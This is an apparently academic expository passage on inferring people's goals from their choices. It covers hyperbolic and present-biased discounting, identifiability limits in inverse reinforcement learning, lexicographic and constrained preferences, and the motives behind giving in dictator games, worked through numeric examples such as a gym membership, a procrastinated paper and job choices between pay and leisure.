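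An observer can infer the discount factor by varying the delay, even without knowing the reward for studying or the worth of the grade. For the student with a discount factor of 0.5, a grade worth 10 adds 5 to the value of studying if it comes after one period, 2.5 after two and 1.25 after three. Her log odds of studying are therefore 1, −1.5 and −2.75. The second drop is half the first, and this ratio is her discount factor. With a delay of four periods, the drop should halve again, taking her log odds to −3.375. If the ratio changes as the delay gets longer, a single stable discount factor doesn't describe her.

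## Choices that go against the agent's own longer-term goals

The student with a discount factor of 0.5 had log odds of 1, −1.5 and −2.75 for studying when her grade came after one, two and three periods. Another student could have the same log odds without a constant discount factor. Suppose an evening of study is worth −6.5 to her and the grade is worth 15, and she multiplies a payoff t periods away by 1/(1 + t). Her weights for the three delays are then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. With a delay of four periods, her log odds would be −3.5, compared with −3.375 for the first student, and an observer would need thousands of evenings to notice the difference.

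The two students differ more clearly when they decide in advance. Suppose the grade comes two periods after the work. On the evening itself, both would rather go out, by a margin of 1.5. One period earlier, the first student halves every value and would still rather go out, by 0.75. The second student, also deciding one period earlier, values a promise to study at −6.5/2 + 15/4 = 0.5, so she makes the promise, but she wants to break it when the evening comes.

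This change of mind is a preference reversal, and the second student's weights are an example of hyperbolic discounting, in which a payoff t periods away has weight 1/(1 + kt). A larger k means less patience. Economists often use a simpler version, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which Sarver (2024), in *Naive Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, traces to Phelps and Pollak in 1968 and Laibson in 1997:

U = u₀ + βδu₁ + βδ²u₂ + βδ³u₃ + …

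Here u₀ is the payoff now, δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β is a number below 1 that reduces every payoff except the present one. Suppose β is 0.4 and δ is almost 1. Two apples tomorrow are then worth about 0.8 of an apple today, so the agent takes one apple today. But if the choice is between one apple in a year and two apples a day later, β reduces both, and she prefers to wait for two. Robert Strotz showed in the 1950s that only a constant discount factor rules out such reversals.

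Preferences can reverse over delays of only minutes. Columbia University's *Time Preferences* describes an experiment in which 60% of thirsty people chose juice now over twice as much juice in five minutes. When both options were delayed by another 20 minutes, only 30% chose the smaller amount. The evidence for such reversals with money is more disputed. According to *How Soon Is Now?*, recent studies have found little or no present bias in choices about money, but many of them delayed even the earliest payment slightly, which may have removed the temptation.

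### The unused gym membership

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example with three steps. A woman can buy a gym membership, which is worth −1 to her, or go home, which is worth 0. If she buys it, she can exercise, which is worth −16, or go home. If she exercises, she gets benefits worth 30 one period later. She weights a reward t periods away by 1/(1 + t).

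| Course of action | Value at the start | Value once she has the membership |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without buying | 0 | |
| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy the benefits | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

At the start, the best plan is to buy the membership and exercise. Once she has bought it, she would rather go home. What she does depends on how she deals with this conflict:

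- A resolute agent sticks to the plan that was best at the start, so she buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent makes the best plan from where she stands and wrongly expects to follow it. She buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent predicts correctly that she would not exercise, so she goes home without buying.

With a constant discount factor, all three would do the same thing.

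Suppose an observer sees the naive woman buy the membership and go home. If he assumes a constant discount factor and no mistakes, he has to conclude that she enjoys buying memberships, since she got nothing else from it. Now suppose he knows the membership is worth −1 and the exercise −16, assumes a discount factor of 0.9, and allows for softmax errors with η = 1. A woman who got no benefit from exercise would buy and go home with probability 0.27, because she might buy by mistake, while a woman for whom the benefits were worth 30 would do so with probability 0.00002. He would favour the wrong hypothesis, that she gets no benefit, by about 16,000 to 1. An observer who knew that she was naive and discounted hyperbolically would give her behaviour a probability of 0.53 under her true rewards.

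The sophisticated woman is also easy to misread. She would give up as much as 1 at the start to make sure she exercised, but she looks like someone with no interest in exercise. Her conflict would show in the gym, but she never goes there, so an observer who sees only her actions misses it. *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models* (2023) finds that it is very hard to test for inconsistency with data that records the choices an agent made but not those she would have made in other situations.

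### What unlimited data leave open

Knowing how the woman discounts is not always enough. Suppose the observer knows that she is naive and has weights of 1/(1 + t), and has watched so many of her choices that he knows their exact probabilities. With η = 1, she buys the membership with probability 0.73 and, once she has it, goes home with probability 0.73. Two quite different sets of rewards predict exactly this:

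| | Wants the benefits | Enjoys buying |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Benefits of exercise | 30 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, buying has a value of 1 at the start and exercising has a value of −1 in the gym. Suppose the observer wants to tell her what she would do with a constant discount factor of 0.9. With the first set of rewards, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 0.9 × 16 + 0.81 × 30 = 8.9, so she should exercise. With the second, she should buy the membership and go home, and the observer can't work out from her choices which advice is right.

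Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is nearly universal in tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps. It arises whenever the agent has some influence over which state comes next and its weight on the next period differs from the discount factor the observer wants to plan with. Every reward function then has a counterpart that leads to exactly the same choices but has a different best policy under the observer's discount factor. The woman gives the next period a weight of 0.5, so the result covers every constant discount factor except 0.5. A second theorem shows that even if the two weights on the next period are equal, the problem still arises in some environments unless the later weights match. The theorems apply to softmax versions of resolute, naive and sophisticated agents.

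Using rewards inferred under one way of discounting to plan under another causes difficulties even for a perfectly consistent agent, such as one with a discount factor of 0.5 whose adviser wants to plan with 0.9. This matters most for inconsistent agents, because an adviser who wants to help them will often want to discount differently than they do.

Outside knowledge can remove the ambiguity. If the observer knows that the membership itself is worth −1 to her, the rest of the plan must be worth 2 at the start, and only values of −16 for the exercise and 30 for the benefits fit her choices.

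### Inferring the bias along with the goal

An observer who doesn't know how an agent discounts can treat the bias as another unknown. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) start with a prior over the agent's utilities, its beliefs, its discount rate k, its softmax noise and its type (non-discounter, naive discounter or sophisticated discounter). They use Bayes' rule to compute how probable each combination is given a series of observed actions.

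The examples involve someone walking through a small town to get lunch. Each restaurant gives one payoff on arrival and another a step later, so a donut can be tempting at close range. In one example, the walker takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Another branch of the donut shop was closer to where the walker started, so someone who had wanted a donut from the beginning would have gone there. If the walker knows the town, the model infers either a lot of random error or a naive agent. A naive agent must value the cafe more than the donut, or it would not have set out for the cafe, but not by enough to resist the donut when it passes the shop.

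In a second example, the walker reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the donut shop. This fits a sophisticated agent that expects to be tempted. It also fits someone who was heading for a noodle shop on that route without knowing it was closed. Both explanations remain possible under the model, and an observer could tell them apart by finding out whether the walker knew the noodle shop was closed.

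Evans and colleagues also tested whether people make similar inferences:

| What participants saw | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two walks, after two earlier walks that suggested a liking for the cafe | 120 | They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation |
| One of the two walks, with no earlier evidence and possible false beliefs | 71 | They explained it by false beliefs or a simple preference more often than by temptation, as the model did |
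| Three lunches, two at the donut shop and one at the cafe by the longer route | 50 | 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe; the model gave this a probability of 0.59 |

In the last experiment, an observer who only counted visits would have said the walker preferred donuts. But the margin of error on the 54% was 7 percentage points, so the participants may have been evenly divided, and the agreement with the model is weaker evidence than it looks. The walker is also fictional, so there are no real preferences to check either answer against.

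### Alice and her deadline

Procrastination can mislead an observer for longer than a single temptation can. Suppose Alice has nine days to write a paper. The writing takes one day and is worth −1, and the finished paper is worth 2.5 a day later. She is naive and weights an outcome t days away by 1/(1 + t). Writing today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, and writing tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she decides to write tomorrow. She makes the same decision on each of the first eight days. On the ninth day she can't put it off any longer, so she writes the paper.

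Someone with a constant discount factor would not plan to do this. She would write the paper on the first day if it were worth the work, because waiting would only delay the gain, and otherwise she would never write it. An observer who assumes constant discounting therefore has to attribute Alice's behaviour to mistakes. After eight days, his best guess is that the paper is worth nothing to her. Once she has written it, his best explanation is that it is worth slightly less than the work, so that she had a one in nine chance of writing it by mistake on any given day. With η = 50 and a discount factor of 0.9, he would estimate its worth to her at 1.06, less than half the true value of 2.5. Even under this explanation, the chance that she would wait until exactly the ninth day is only 4%.

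With the same η, a naive hyperbolic discounter with Alice's true rewards would wait until the ninth day 88% of the time. An observer who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely would now favour procrastination by 20 to 1.

These odds depend on the assumption that the work is equally unpleasant every day. If it varies, a consistent person may wait for an easy day and accept a harder one as the deadline approaches. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) prove that if the net benefit of doing a task varies randomly from day to day, the probability of doing it, if it isn't already done, rises towards the deadline. They also prove that any data with this pattern fit any values of β and δ, as long as the observer can choose the distribution of daily benefits freely. Watching Alice meet a hundred deadlines would therefore not show whether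 she procrastinates, unless the observer also knew something about how her net benefit from the work varies from day to day.

### Two systems

Psychologists often explain temptation as a conflict between a fast, automatic system 1 and a slow, deliberate system 2, both of which are always present. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) gives each system its own reward function and discount factor. System 1 proposes its best option, and system 2 can override it for a penalty of ψ times what system 1 loses.

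Suppose a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut is worth 1 to system 1 and −1 to system 2, and the smoothie is worth 0 to system 1 and 1 to system 2. Eating the donut now has a total value of −1, its value to system 2, because there is nothing to override. Drinking the smoothie now has a total value of 1 − ψ, so she chooses it only if ψ is at most 2. When she chooses today what to have tomorrow, each system discounts its own rewards. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, she chooses the smoothie for tomorrow if ψ is at most 3.3. If ψ is 3, she eats a donut today and orders a smoothie for tomorrow.

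Peysakhovich simulated such agents, with a ψ of 5, on a grid that contained a donut and a kale smoothie. When they started far from the donut, they walked around it to reach the kale, and one version stayed far away from it. When they started close to the donut, they ate it. A standard IRL method, given the true discount factors and 50 walks, inferred that the agents liked donuts, because a rational agent would not otherwise eat one. A designer who relied on this result might build an assistant that brought donuts to a dieter.

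A version of IRL with two systems correctly found that only system 1 liked donuts, but it needed the right assumption about whether system 1 anticipates that system 2 will override it later. With the wrong assumption, it ranked the preferences correctly in one case and incorrectly in the other. These tests used data generated by the model itself, so they show that an observer can recover two reward functions if people work this way, but not that people do.

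The model also implies that temptation can make the dieter worse off even when she resists it. If ψ is 1.5, she drinks the kale, but its total value is −0.5. Without the donut in sight, the kale's total value would be 1, so she would pay to have the donut removed. A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter who knew that she would resist would pay nothing. An observer could therefore get evidence about which model fits her by offering to remove a temptation that she usually resists.

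### Measuring present bias

Present bias is hard to separate from ordinary impatience using only records of choices. Abbring and colleagues extended the method of exclusion restrictions to sophisticated quasi-hyperbolic agents, who foresee their own present bias. The observer needs at least two restrictions for these agents. With choices from only two periods, the observer can learn the product of β, which measures present bias, and δ, the standard discount factor, but not either number separately. With three or more periods, the observer can usually narrow them down to a finite number of pairs, and sometimes to one.

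This works well only with perfect data. Abbring and colleagues simulated a million agents over three periods, with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.5. They could recover both values from the exact choice probabilities. But when they used 100 simulated data sets with ordinary sampling error, their estimates of β and δ varied widely, although the product stayed close to 0.4. When they fitted a model with a constant discount factor to the same kind of data, they estimated that factor at 0.40. An observer could thus measure quite precisely how much the agents cared about the next period without knowing whether they would keep to their plans.

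The method infers β only indirectly, from a combination of choices that no single constant discount factor can explain. A more direct approach is to ask people to choose in advance and then let them change their minds. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen did this with snacks in a 1998 study. About 50% of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead, but only 20% did when the time came.

*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that even people with consistent preferences can order a healthy snack in advance and then switch to an unhealthy one. Suppose that on 80% of days people prefer the unhealthy snack by 1, and on the other 20% they have eaten too much and prefer the healthy one by 5. Someone who doesn't know which kind of day it will be should order the healthy snack, because the unhealthy one's expected advantage is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2.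 When the day comes, she will usually switch. If 38% of people don't know in advance and the rest do, about 50% order the healthy snack and 20% eat it, as in the study.

Strack and Taubinsky consider options that lie along one dimension, where people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. They prove that the only choices that rule out consistency in this case are those of an agent who prefers one option to another in advance but always prefers the second when the time comes. They know of no study that found this. They also estimated β from one set of typical results from experiments in which people divide work between two dates. The estimate ranged from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what they assumed about how burdensome the work was and when people learned this. A β above 1 would mean that people gave the future too much weight.

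Their solution is to measure preferences in money that people will receive later, since its worth shouldn't depend on how hungry they are today. Suppose a person would give up $1 of this money in advance to get the healthy snack instead of the unhealthy one. When the day comes, there is a 0.8 probability that she would give up $1 for the unhealthy snack, and a 0.2 probability that she would give up $5 for the healthy one. On average, the healthy snack is then worth only $0.20 more to her. A consistent person's average would have stayed at $1, so hunger can't explain the difference.

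### Commitment as evidence

Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for people who pay to restrict their own later choices. Someone with a constant discount factor has no reason to do this, because she expects her later choices to match what she prefers now. The sophisticated woman might sign a contract that fined her 2 for leaving the gym without exercising. Exercising would then be worth −1 to her and leaving −2, so she would exercise and never pay the fine. Signing this contract would be better evidence that she wanted to exercise than any choice she made without it.

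But an observer learns little from someone who does not sign. The naive woman has the same bias but sees no need for a contract. A sophisticated person may also refuse, because she might later have a good reason to change her mind, such as an injury.

People sometimes sign commitment contracts for reasons other than resisting temptation. In an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 people, *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) found that about half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. Whether people accepted had little to do with estimates of their inconsistency, and demand for the contracts fell when the researchers made people more aware of that inconsistency. Many may have accepted without thinking carefully about the contract. An observer should therefore check whether a person turns down the opposite contract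 before treating her acceptance as evidence of a long-term goal.

A broken commitment is also ambiguous. If the woman underestimates her bias and agrees to a fine of only 0.5, she will go home and pay it, although she wanted to exercise when she signed. Something similar may have happened in the field experiment in *When Commitment Fails*, where people on low incomes chose their own savings plans and penalties. Of those who opened an account, 55% defaulted and lost money, possibly because the penalties they had chosen were too weak. An observer who concluded from the defaults that these people didn't want to save could easily be wrong. Demand for commitment also can't show which model of temptation is right. John, who ran the experiment, notes that models with two systems predict it too.

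### Which self counts

An observer who knows the woman's rewards and her bias still has to decide what it would mean to help her. She wants to exercise at the start but wants to go home once she is in the gym, and both preferences follow from the same rewards.

One view is that the earlier plan should count. When she plans far enough ahead, she gives neighbouring periods almost the same weight, so her plan depends on what each step is worth to her and hardly at all on which comes first. Without any discounting, the membership, the exercise and the benefits add up to 13. She prefers to go home only when the effort is immediate. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, two economists who study procrastination, therefore judged outcomes by what they called long-run utility, which sets β to 1. Peysakhovich reaches a similar position by taking system 2's reward function as the person's true one. He points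 out that this gives a single standard for judging whether an intervention helps, whereas in a discounting model one must ask which period's self matters. But this standard assumes that the deliberate system is more truly the dieter than the other system is, and none of her choices can show that.

The opposing view is that the earlier self has no special authority. The earlier self also judges from one point in time, and people find it easy to be strict about effort that someone else, or they themselves next week, will have to make. Skalse and Abate note that once preferences change with time, it is no longer clear what makes one policy better than another. *Time consistency and stationarity*, a philosophical essay, questions whether such a change is irrational. The later self may also know more. In Strack and Taubinsky's example, people who ordered the healthy snack and then switched had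 found out how hungry they were, and an assistant that held them to their orders would have made them worse off.

The first view seems stronger when only the distance to the reward has changed, as in the gym example, and the second seems stronger when the person has learned something since making the plan. An observer who sees only a broken plan often can't tell these cases apart, but he can sometimes help without deciding between the two selves. By the woman's preferences at the start, buying the membership and then going home is the worst outcome, and once she is in the gym, she gains nothing from having bought it. If he tells her beforehand that she probably won't exercise, she can save her money or look for a contract with a large enough fine for not exercising.

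## Weighing several goals of one's own

The woman with the gym membership wanted different things at different times. People also have goals that pull against each other for years without any change of mind, such as pay and leisure or duty and pleasure. Suppose a woman is choosing between jobs, and an observer scores each job on pay and leisure, so that (5, 2) means 5 units of pay and 2 of leisure. The simplest model of how she weighs them is a weighted sum:

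utility = w × pay + (1 − w) × leisure

If she takes (5, 2) over (3, 3), she gives up 1 unit of leisure for 2 of pay, so w must be at least 1/3. If she then takes (3, 5) over (6, 3), she gives up 3 units of pay for 2 of leisure, so w can be at most 0.4. The observer can narrow this range by offering her two options that she would value equally at some w within it. For example, she would be indifferent between (8, 1) and (3, 4) if w were 0.375.

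A weight between 1/3 and 0.4 means that one unit of pay is worth between 0.5 and 0.67 units of leisure to her. If the observer had recorded pay in units half as large, the same choices would have put the weight between 0.2 and 0.25, so the weight doesn't measure how much she cares about pay in general.

If she chooses by the softmax rule, the observer has to estimate the weights from noisy comparisons. In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, Cherukuri and Lala (2025) work out how many comparisons this takes when they reflect a hidden weighted sum of the goals. The number grows in proportion to the number of goals and inversely with the square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. They also prove that no method can beat this rate. The paper includes no experiments. Its algorithm needs each option's score on every goal in advance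 and estimates only the weights. Assuming known scores is reasonable for pay and leisure, but for duty and pleasure the scores may be harder to find than the weights.

### A choice that no weighting explains

Suppose she next takes (4, 4) over both (10, 0) and (0, 10). Whatever the weight, (4, 4) is worth 4. It is at least as good as (10, 0) only if w is at most 0.4, and at least as good as (0, 10) only if w is at least 0.6, so no weight fits. (Negative weights on both goals would fit, but then she would have to dislike both pay and leisure.)

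Her choice is not irrational. All three jobs are on the Pareto front, meaning no other job on offer is better on one goal without being worse on the other. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that weighted sums can reach the whole front only when it is convex. This front isn't convex, because an even mix of the two extreme jobs would give (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both goals. Cherukuri and Lala's algorithm searches for the front by trying many weightings, so it would never find the job she took.

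A single utility function can still explain all three of her choices if each extra unit of pay or leisure is worth less than the one before. For example, 0.67 × √pay + √leisure fits them. So does a different rule, under which she rejects any job with less than 1 unit of either and otherwise gives pay a weight of 0.35. The observer can tell these explanations apart by offering her a choice between (0, 12) and (4, 4). Under the square-root function, (0, 12) is worth 3.46 and (4, 4) is worth 3.34, so she would take the job with no pay. Under the other rule, she would refuse a job with no pay however much leisure it offered.

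Curved utilities cause more trouble when pay and leisure build up over many steps. If she cares about the square root of her total pay, today's pay is worth less to her the more she has already earned. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that if any single reward function can replace several, a weighted sum of them can. An IRL method that infers one reward for each step therefore can't represent her goals unless the observer includes her totals so far in the state.

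### Strict priorities and thresholds

Some people may not trade one goal against another. A person with a lexicographic preference for pay compares jobs by pay and considers leisure only to break ties, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. A less extreme rule uses a threshold. She may want enough pay, say 3 units, and after that as much leisure as possible. This would explain why she took (4, 4) over both extremes, but no pay threshold explains both of her first two choices, because 3 units would have to be too little when she took (5, 2) over (3, 3) and enough when she took (3, 5) over (6, 3).

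Strict priorities conflict with continuity, a standard axiom of rational choice. It requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Someone who puts survival above everything else would turn down a pay rise that came with any chance of death, even one in a billion. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Melvin Hausner's 1954 proof that an agent who satisfies the other axioms but not continuity acts as if she had a list of utilities and compared options on the first, then on the second if they tied, and so on.

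An observer with a finite list of options can't tell a person with strict priorities from one with extreme weights. If pay and leisure are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the sum 11 × pay + leisure ranks every job exactly as a strict priority for pay does, because one unit of pay outweighs the largest possible difference in leisure. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) gives the general method for m goals, which is to multiply goal i by B^(m−i) for some large number B. With three goals scored from 0 to 10, weights of 121, 11 and 1 are enough. Planners also use such weights deliberately. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) assigns completed work such a large weight that no saving in routing costs can outweigh it.

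The weighted sum imitates a strict priority for pay only because pay can't differ by less than 1. If smaller differences are possible, a strict priority for pay ranks (5.01, 0) above (5, 10), but the weighted sum scores it 9.89 lower. A larger weight on pay would fix this case but fail for an even smaller difference. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) shows that when outcomes vary continuously, no weights can guarantee the choice that a strict priority would make. Gambles can create small differences even when pay comes in whole units, since a 1% chance of one more unit adds only 0.01 to expected pay. An observer can therefore test for a strict priority by offering the agent a tiny gain on the top goal in exchange for a large loss on another.

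### Inferring an order of priorities

Most people would fail that test even if pay came first for them, because they would ignore a difference of 0.01. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, allow for this with a threshold on each goal. The probability that option x is significantly better than option y on goal i is:

P(x better on i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(y) − εᵢ)))

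Here rᵢ is the score on goal i, α sets how reliable the comparison is, and εᵢ is how large a difference has to be before the agent is more likely than not to treat it as significant. If neither option is significantly better on the top goal, the next goal decides, and so on. The method searches for the scores, thresholds and order that make the observed comparisons most probable. Earlier methods for lexicographic preferences needed a list of the relevant attributes and inferred only their order.

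Thresholds can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose the job-seeker ignores differences in pay below 1. She takes (4, 6) over (4.6, 4) and (4.6, 4) over (5.2, 2), both times because the pay is close and the leisure is better. But she takes (5.2, 2) over (4, 6), because the pay now differs by 1.2. No utility function fits these three choices. Hüyük and colleagues use a similar example to show that two ordered reward functions can describe preferences that a single function cannot. An observer who tested only for consistency would conclude that she has no stable goals.

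They tested the method on simulated cancer treatment, where chemotherapy shrinks the tumour but also lowers the white blood cell count. The simulated experts wanted an average count of at least 5 and, as a second priority, the smallest possible tumour. From 1,000 noisy comparisons between courses of treatment, the method learned to predict new comparisons with 92.4% accuracy. A method that inferred a single reward from the same comparisons reached 89.1%, and Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, which used the treatments themselves, reached 88.1%. The advantage is small given that the new method's accuracy varied by 2.7 points between repeats. The simulated experts also followed the same rule that the method assumes.

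Hüyük and colleagues also analysed real liver transplants in the United States in 2019, with 4,070 patients and 3,942 organs. Need meant how soon a patient would die without a transplant, and benefit meant how many extra days of life the organ would bring. In a single reward function, one day of need was worth about 1.6 days of benefit. The ordered model put need first, and they concluded that once the gap in need exceeded 65 days, no benefit could outweigh it.

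That conclusion sounds stricter than the fitted model is. In the model, the needier patient has only about an even chance of being preferred over someone with a very large benefit when the gap is 65 days, and a 96% chance when it is about 300 days. The order may also reflect the allocation procedure more than anyone's values, because the system offers organs to the sickest patients first and doctors then accept or decline them partly based on benefit.

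### Letting people say that they can't compare

Someone who finds two jobs hard to compare might say so if given the option. Drago and colleagues study comparisons with four possible answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. In their model, "incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences between two options become more uneven across the goals. If one job scores 4 on both pay and leisure and another scores 10 on pay and 0 on leisure, "incomparable" would be a likely answer, since the second job is 6 points better on pay and the first is 4 points better on leisure.

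With two goals, an observer who has unlimited answers of this kind can identify both, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, the observer can still identify the sum of the goals, but infinitely many sets of goals give the same answers, because the answers depend only on the sum and spread of the differences between the options on each goal. For example, an option that is 2 better on one goal and 1 worse on two others gets the same answers as one that is 1.73 better on one goal, 1.73 worse on another and equal on the third. Someone who watches ordinary choices learns less, because a person who can't compare two jobs still has to take one.

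*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives designers a way around the problem. Each comparison comes with a stated set of weights, and the algorithm learns a separate reward for each goal. An observer trying to discover someone's weights can't use this method, because it requires knowing them already.

### Inferring constraints

A goal can also limit how someone pursues her other goals. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) argues that most reward functions amount to doing one task while avoiding certain other things. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) define the field of the same name as the attempt to infer those limits from the behaviour of people who respect them.

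Suppose a man can walk to work through a park, which is worth 2 to him, or around it, which is worth 1. With η = 1, he should go around 27% of the time. The probability that he goes around ten days in a row is then about 2 in a million, but it is 1 if the park is off limits to him. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses this reasoning, taking an agent's other rewards as known and looking for the constraints that make its behaviour most probable.

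A penalty for entering the park can explain the same walks as a constraint against entering it. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show why the difference between the two matters. A penalty of 1.5 lowers the value of the park route from 2 to 0.5, enough to explain why he goes around. If the park route later becomes worth 2.5 and the way around only 0.5, the park route is still worth 1 after the penalty, so an assistant that had inferred the penalty would send him through the park, while one that had inferred a constraint would not.

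Yue and colleagues found the same in four grid worlds. When they raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to values between 2 and 15 and made movement less predictable, agents with inferred penalties entered forbidden squares, while agents with inferred constraints learned to avoid them. Constraints take more data to infer. With a discount factor of 0.9, the number of samples guaranteed to be enough is about 100 times larger. The experts in these tests did follow constraints, so the results don't show that people do. If the man merely disliked the park, an assistant that treated it as forbidden would keep him out even in an emergency.

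Watching several people can help, because they may share a constraint but have different tastes. Shah and colleagues simulated walkers who preferred grass or rocks but could not enter water. Their method located the constraints with an error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. However, sorting the walkers by taste contributed little. Over 50 repeats, the error was 0.027 with one type and 0.023 with two, a difference smaller than the variation between repeats. The walkers also disliked water, so the experiment couldn't show whether the method can distinguish a dislike from a prohibition.

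The observer also has to decide how much a constraint must improve the fit before he accepts it. Assuming the park is off limits raises the log probability of each walk by 1.31. Shah and colleagues tried minimum improvements from 0.01 to 2. With a minimum of 2, an observer would miss the man's constraint.

### Telling a weight, a ranking and a limit apart

Suppose three women are choosing between jobs that involve night shifts. One counts each weekly night shift as a loss of 2 units of pay. Another always wants the fewest night shifts and uses pay to break ties. The third accepts at most one night shift a week and otherwise wants the most pay.

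| Jobs on offer | Weight | Ranking | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 5 with one night, or 6 with two | Pay 5 | Pay 5 | Pay 5 |
| Pay 5 with no nights, or 6 with one | Pay 5 | Pay 5 | Pay 6 |
| Pay 5 with one night, or 20 with two | Pay 20 | Pay 5 | Pay 5 |
| Pay 5 with two nights, or 20 with three | Pay 20 | Pay 5 | Neither, if she can refuse |

The observer learns nothing from the first pair of jobs. Raising the pay reveals the weight, and offering choices within the limit lets the observer tell the limit from the ranking. The observer can also learn from a choice in which every option breaks the limit. Hüyük and colleagues treat a constraint as a top-priority goal that is either met or not. On that view, a woman who had to take one of the last two jobs would choose the one that paid 20, because both fail the constraint equally.

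A limit of zero leads to the same choices as the ranking whenever some option meets that limit. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to get past a danger zone. The agent takes the longer, safe path under either a strict priority for safety or a ban on entering the zone, but cuts through the zone if the penalty for entering is moderate.

Refusals can never prove that someone has a strict ranking or limit. A woman who turns down a payment of 20 for one extra night shift may value avoiding it at more than 20, and the observer can only keep raising the offer. If she accepts a higher offer, he has good evidence of a trade-off, unless she made a mistake.

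A limit on an average produces a different pattern of choices. Suppose a woman chooses each week between pay of 10 with two night shifts and pay of 4 with none, and she allows herself an average of one night shift a week. She does best by taking each option half the time. A softmax chooser might also split the weeks evenly, but if pay for a week with night shifts rose to 12, the softmax chooser would take that option more often, while the woman with the limit would still take it half the time.

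### Routines that look like goals

An observer can also infer a goal that a person doesn't have, because people often plan in large chunks. Someone crossing a city may consider only walking or taking a taxi, although borrowing a friend's bicycle would be faster. An observer who assumes that she compared every option may conclude that she likes riding in taxis. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) therefore models an agent that pursues subgoals under a larger goal. The agent applies the softmax rule to whole routines, such as "go to the office", as well as to single steps.

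In one example, a taxi driver has to take a passenger to a landmark near his office. He knows the way to the office well, so he drives there first and then turns back to the landmark. Each move lowers his reward by 1, except on a few streets where it has no effect, and the observer has to work out which streets those are. A standard Bayesian method treats the detour as evidence that he likes the streets along it. After five simulated trips, it gave the true rewards a probability below 0.03. The hierarchical method gave them 0.55, even though the observer had to infer the driver's routines at the same time. In a version where the observer knew the routines, more trips lowered the probability that the standard method gave the true rewards.

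Cundy and Filan also tried the method on Wikispeedia, a game in which people click through Wikipedia links to reach a target article. Many players first head for a well-connected page such as "United States". The model assumed about 150 such intermediate pages. Cundy and Filan gave it the start of a player's path and tested whether it could distinguish the true target from another article equally far away. Including the intermediate pages raised its accuracy from 62% to 66%, still below the best earlier method, which used hand-made features of the text. The improvement is modest, but it was measured on real players, whereas the taxi driver followed the model's assumptions.

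The method is hard to scale because the number of ways to divide a path into routines grows exponentially. If the observer can talk to the driver, it is easier to show him the direct way to the landmark. If he keeps driving past his office after learning it, he probably likes those streets.

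## Motives behind a single act of giving

The job-seeker was weighing two things she wanted for herself. A student who writes up her notes for a friend gives up an evening for someone else, but she may expect a favour in return if they will meet again. Economists try to rule this out with the dictator game. One player, the dictator, decides how to divide some money with an anonymous stranger, who can only accept the result. A dictator who cared only about her own money would keep all of it. Andreoni and Miller (2002) report in *Giving According to GARP* that dictators in a 1994 experiment gave away an average of 22% of $5 and 23% of $10.

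In a dictator game, the player who divides the money might give some to a stranger because she wants him to have more, or because she dislikes having more than he does. She might enjoy the act of giving, a motive the economist James Andreoni called "warm glow". Or she might want to look generous, to the experimenter or to herself.

The motives that depend only on who ends up with what fit into one utility function:

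U = s × own + a × other − e × max(other − own, 0) − g × max(own − other, 0)

Here "own" and "other" are the two players' payoffs, and a/s is her altruism weight. Economists call e "envy" and g "guilt", although this kind of guilt doesn't require her to have done anything wrong. It lowers her utility whenever she has more than the other player. Suppose four people can choose between payoffs written as (own, other), and that s is 1 for all of them:

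| Chooser | Value of (4, 1) | Value of (3, 3) | Value of (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist (a = 0.6) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Dislikes being ahead (g = 0.4) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Dislikes any gap (e = g = 0.4) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
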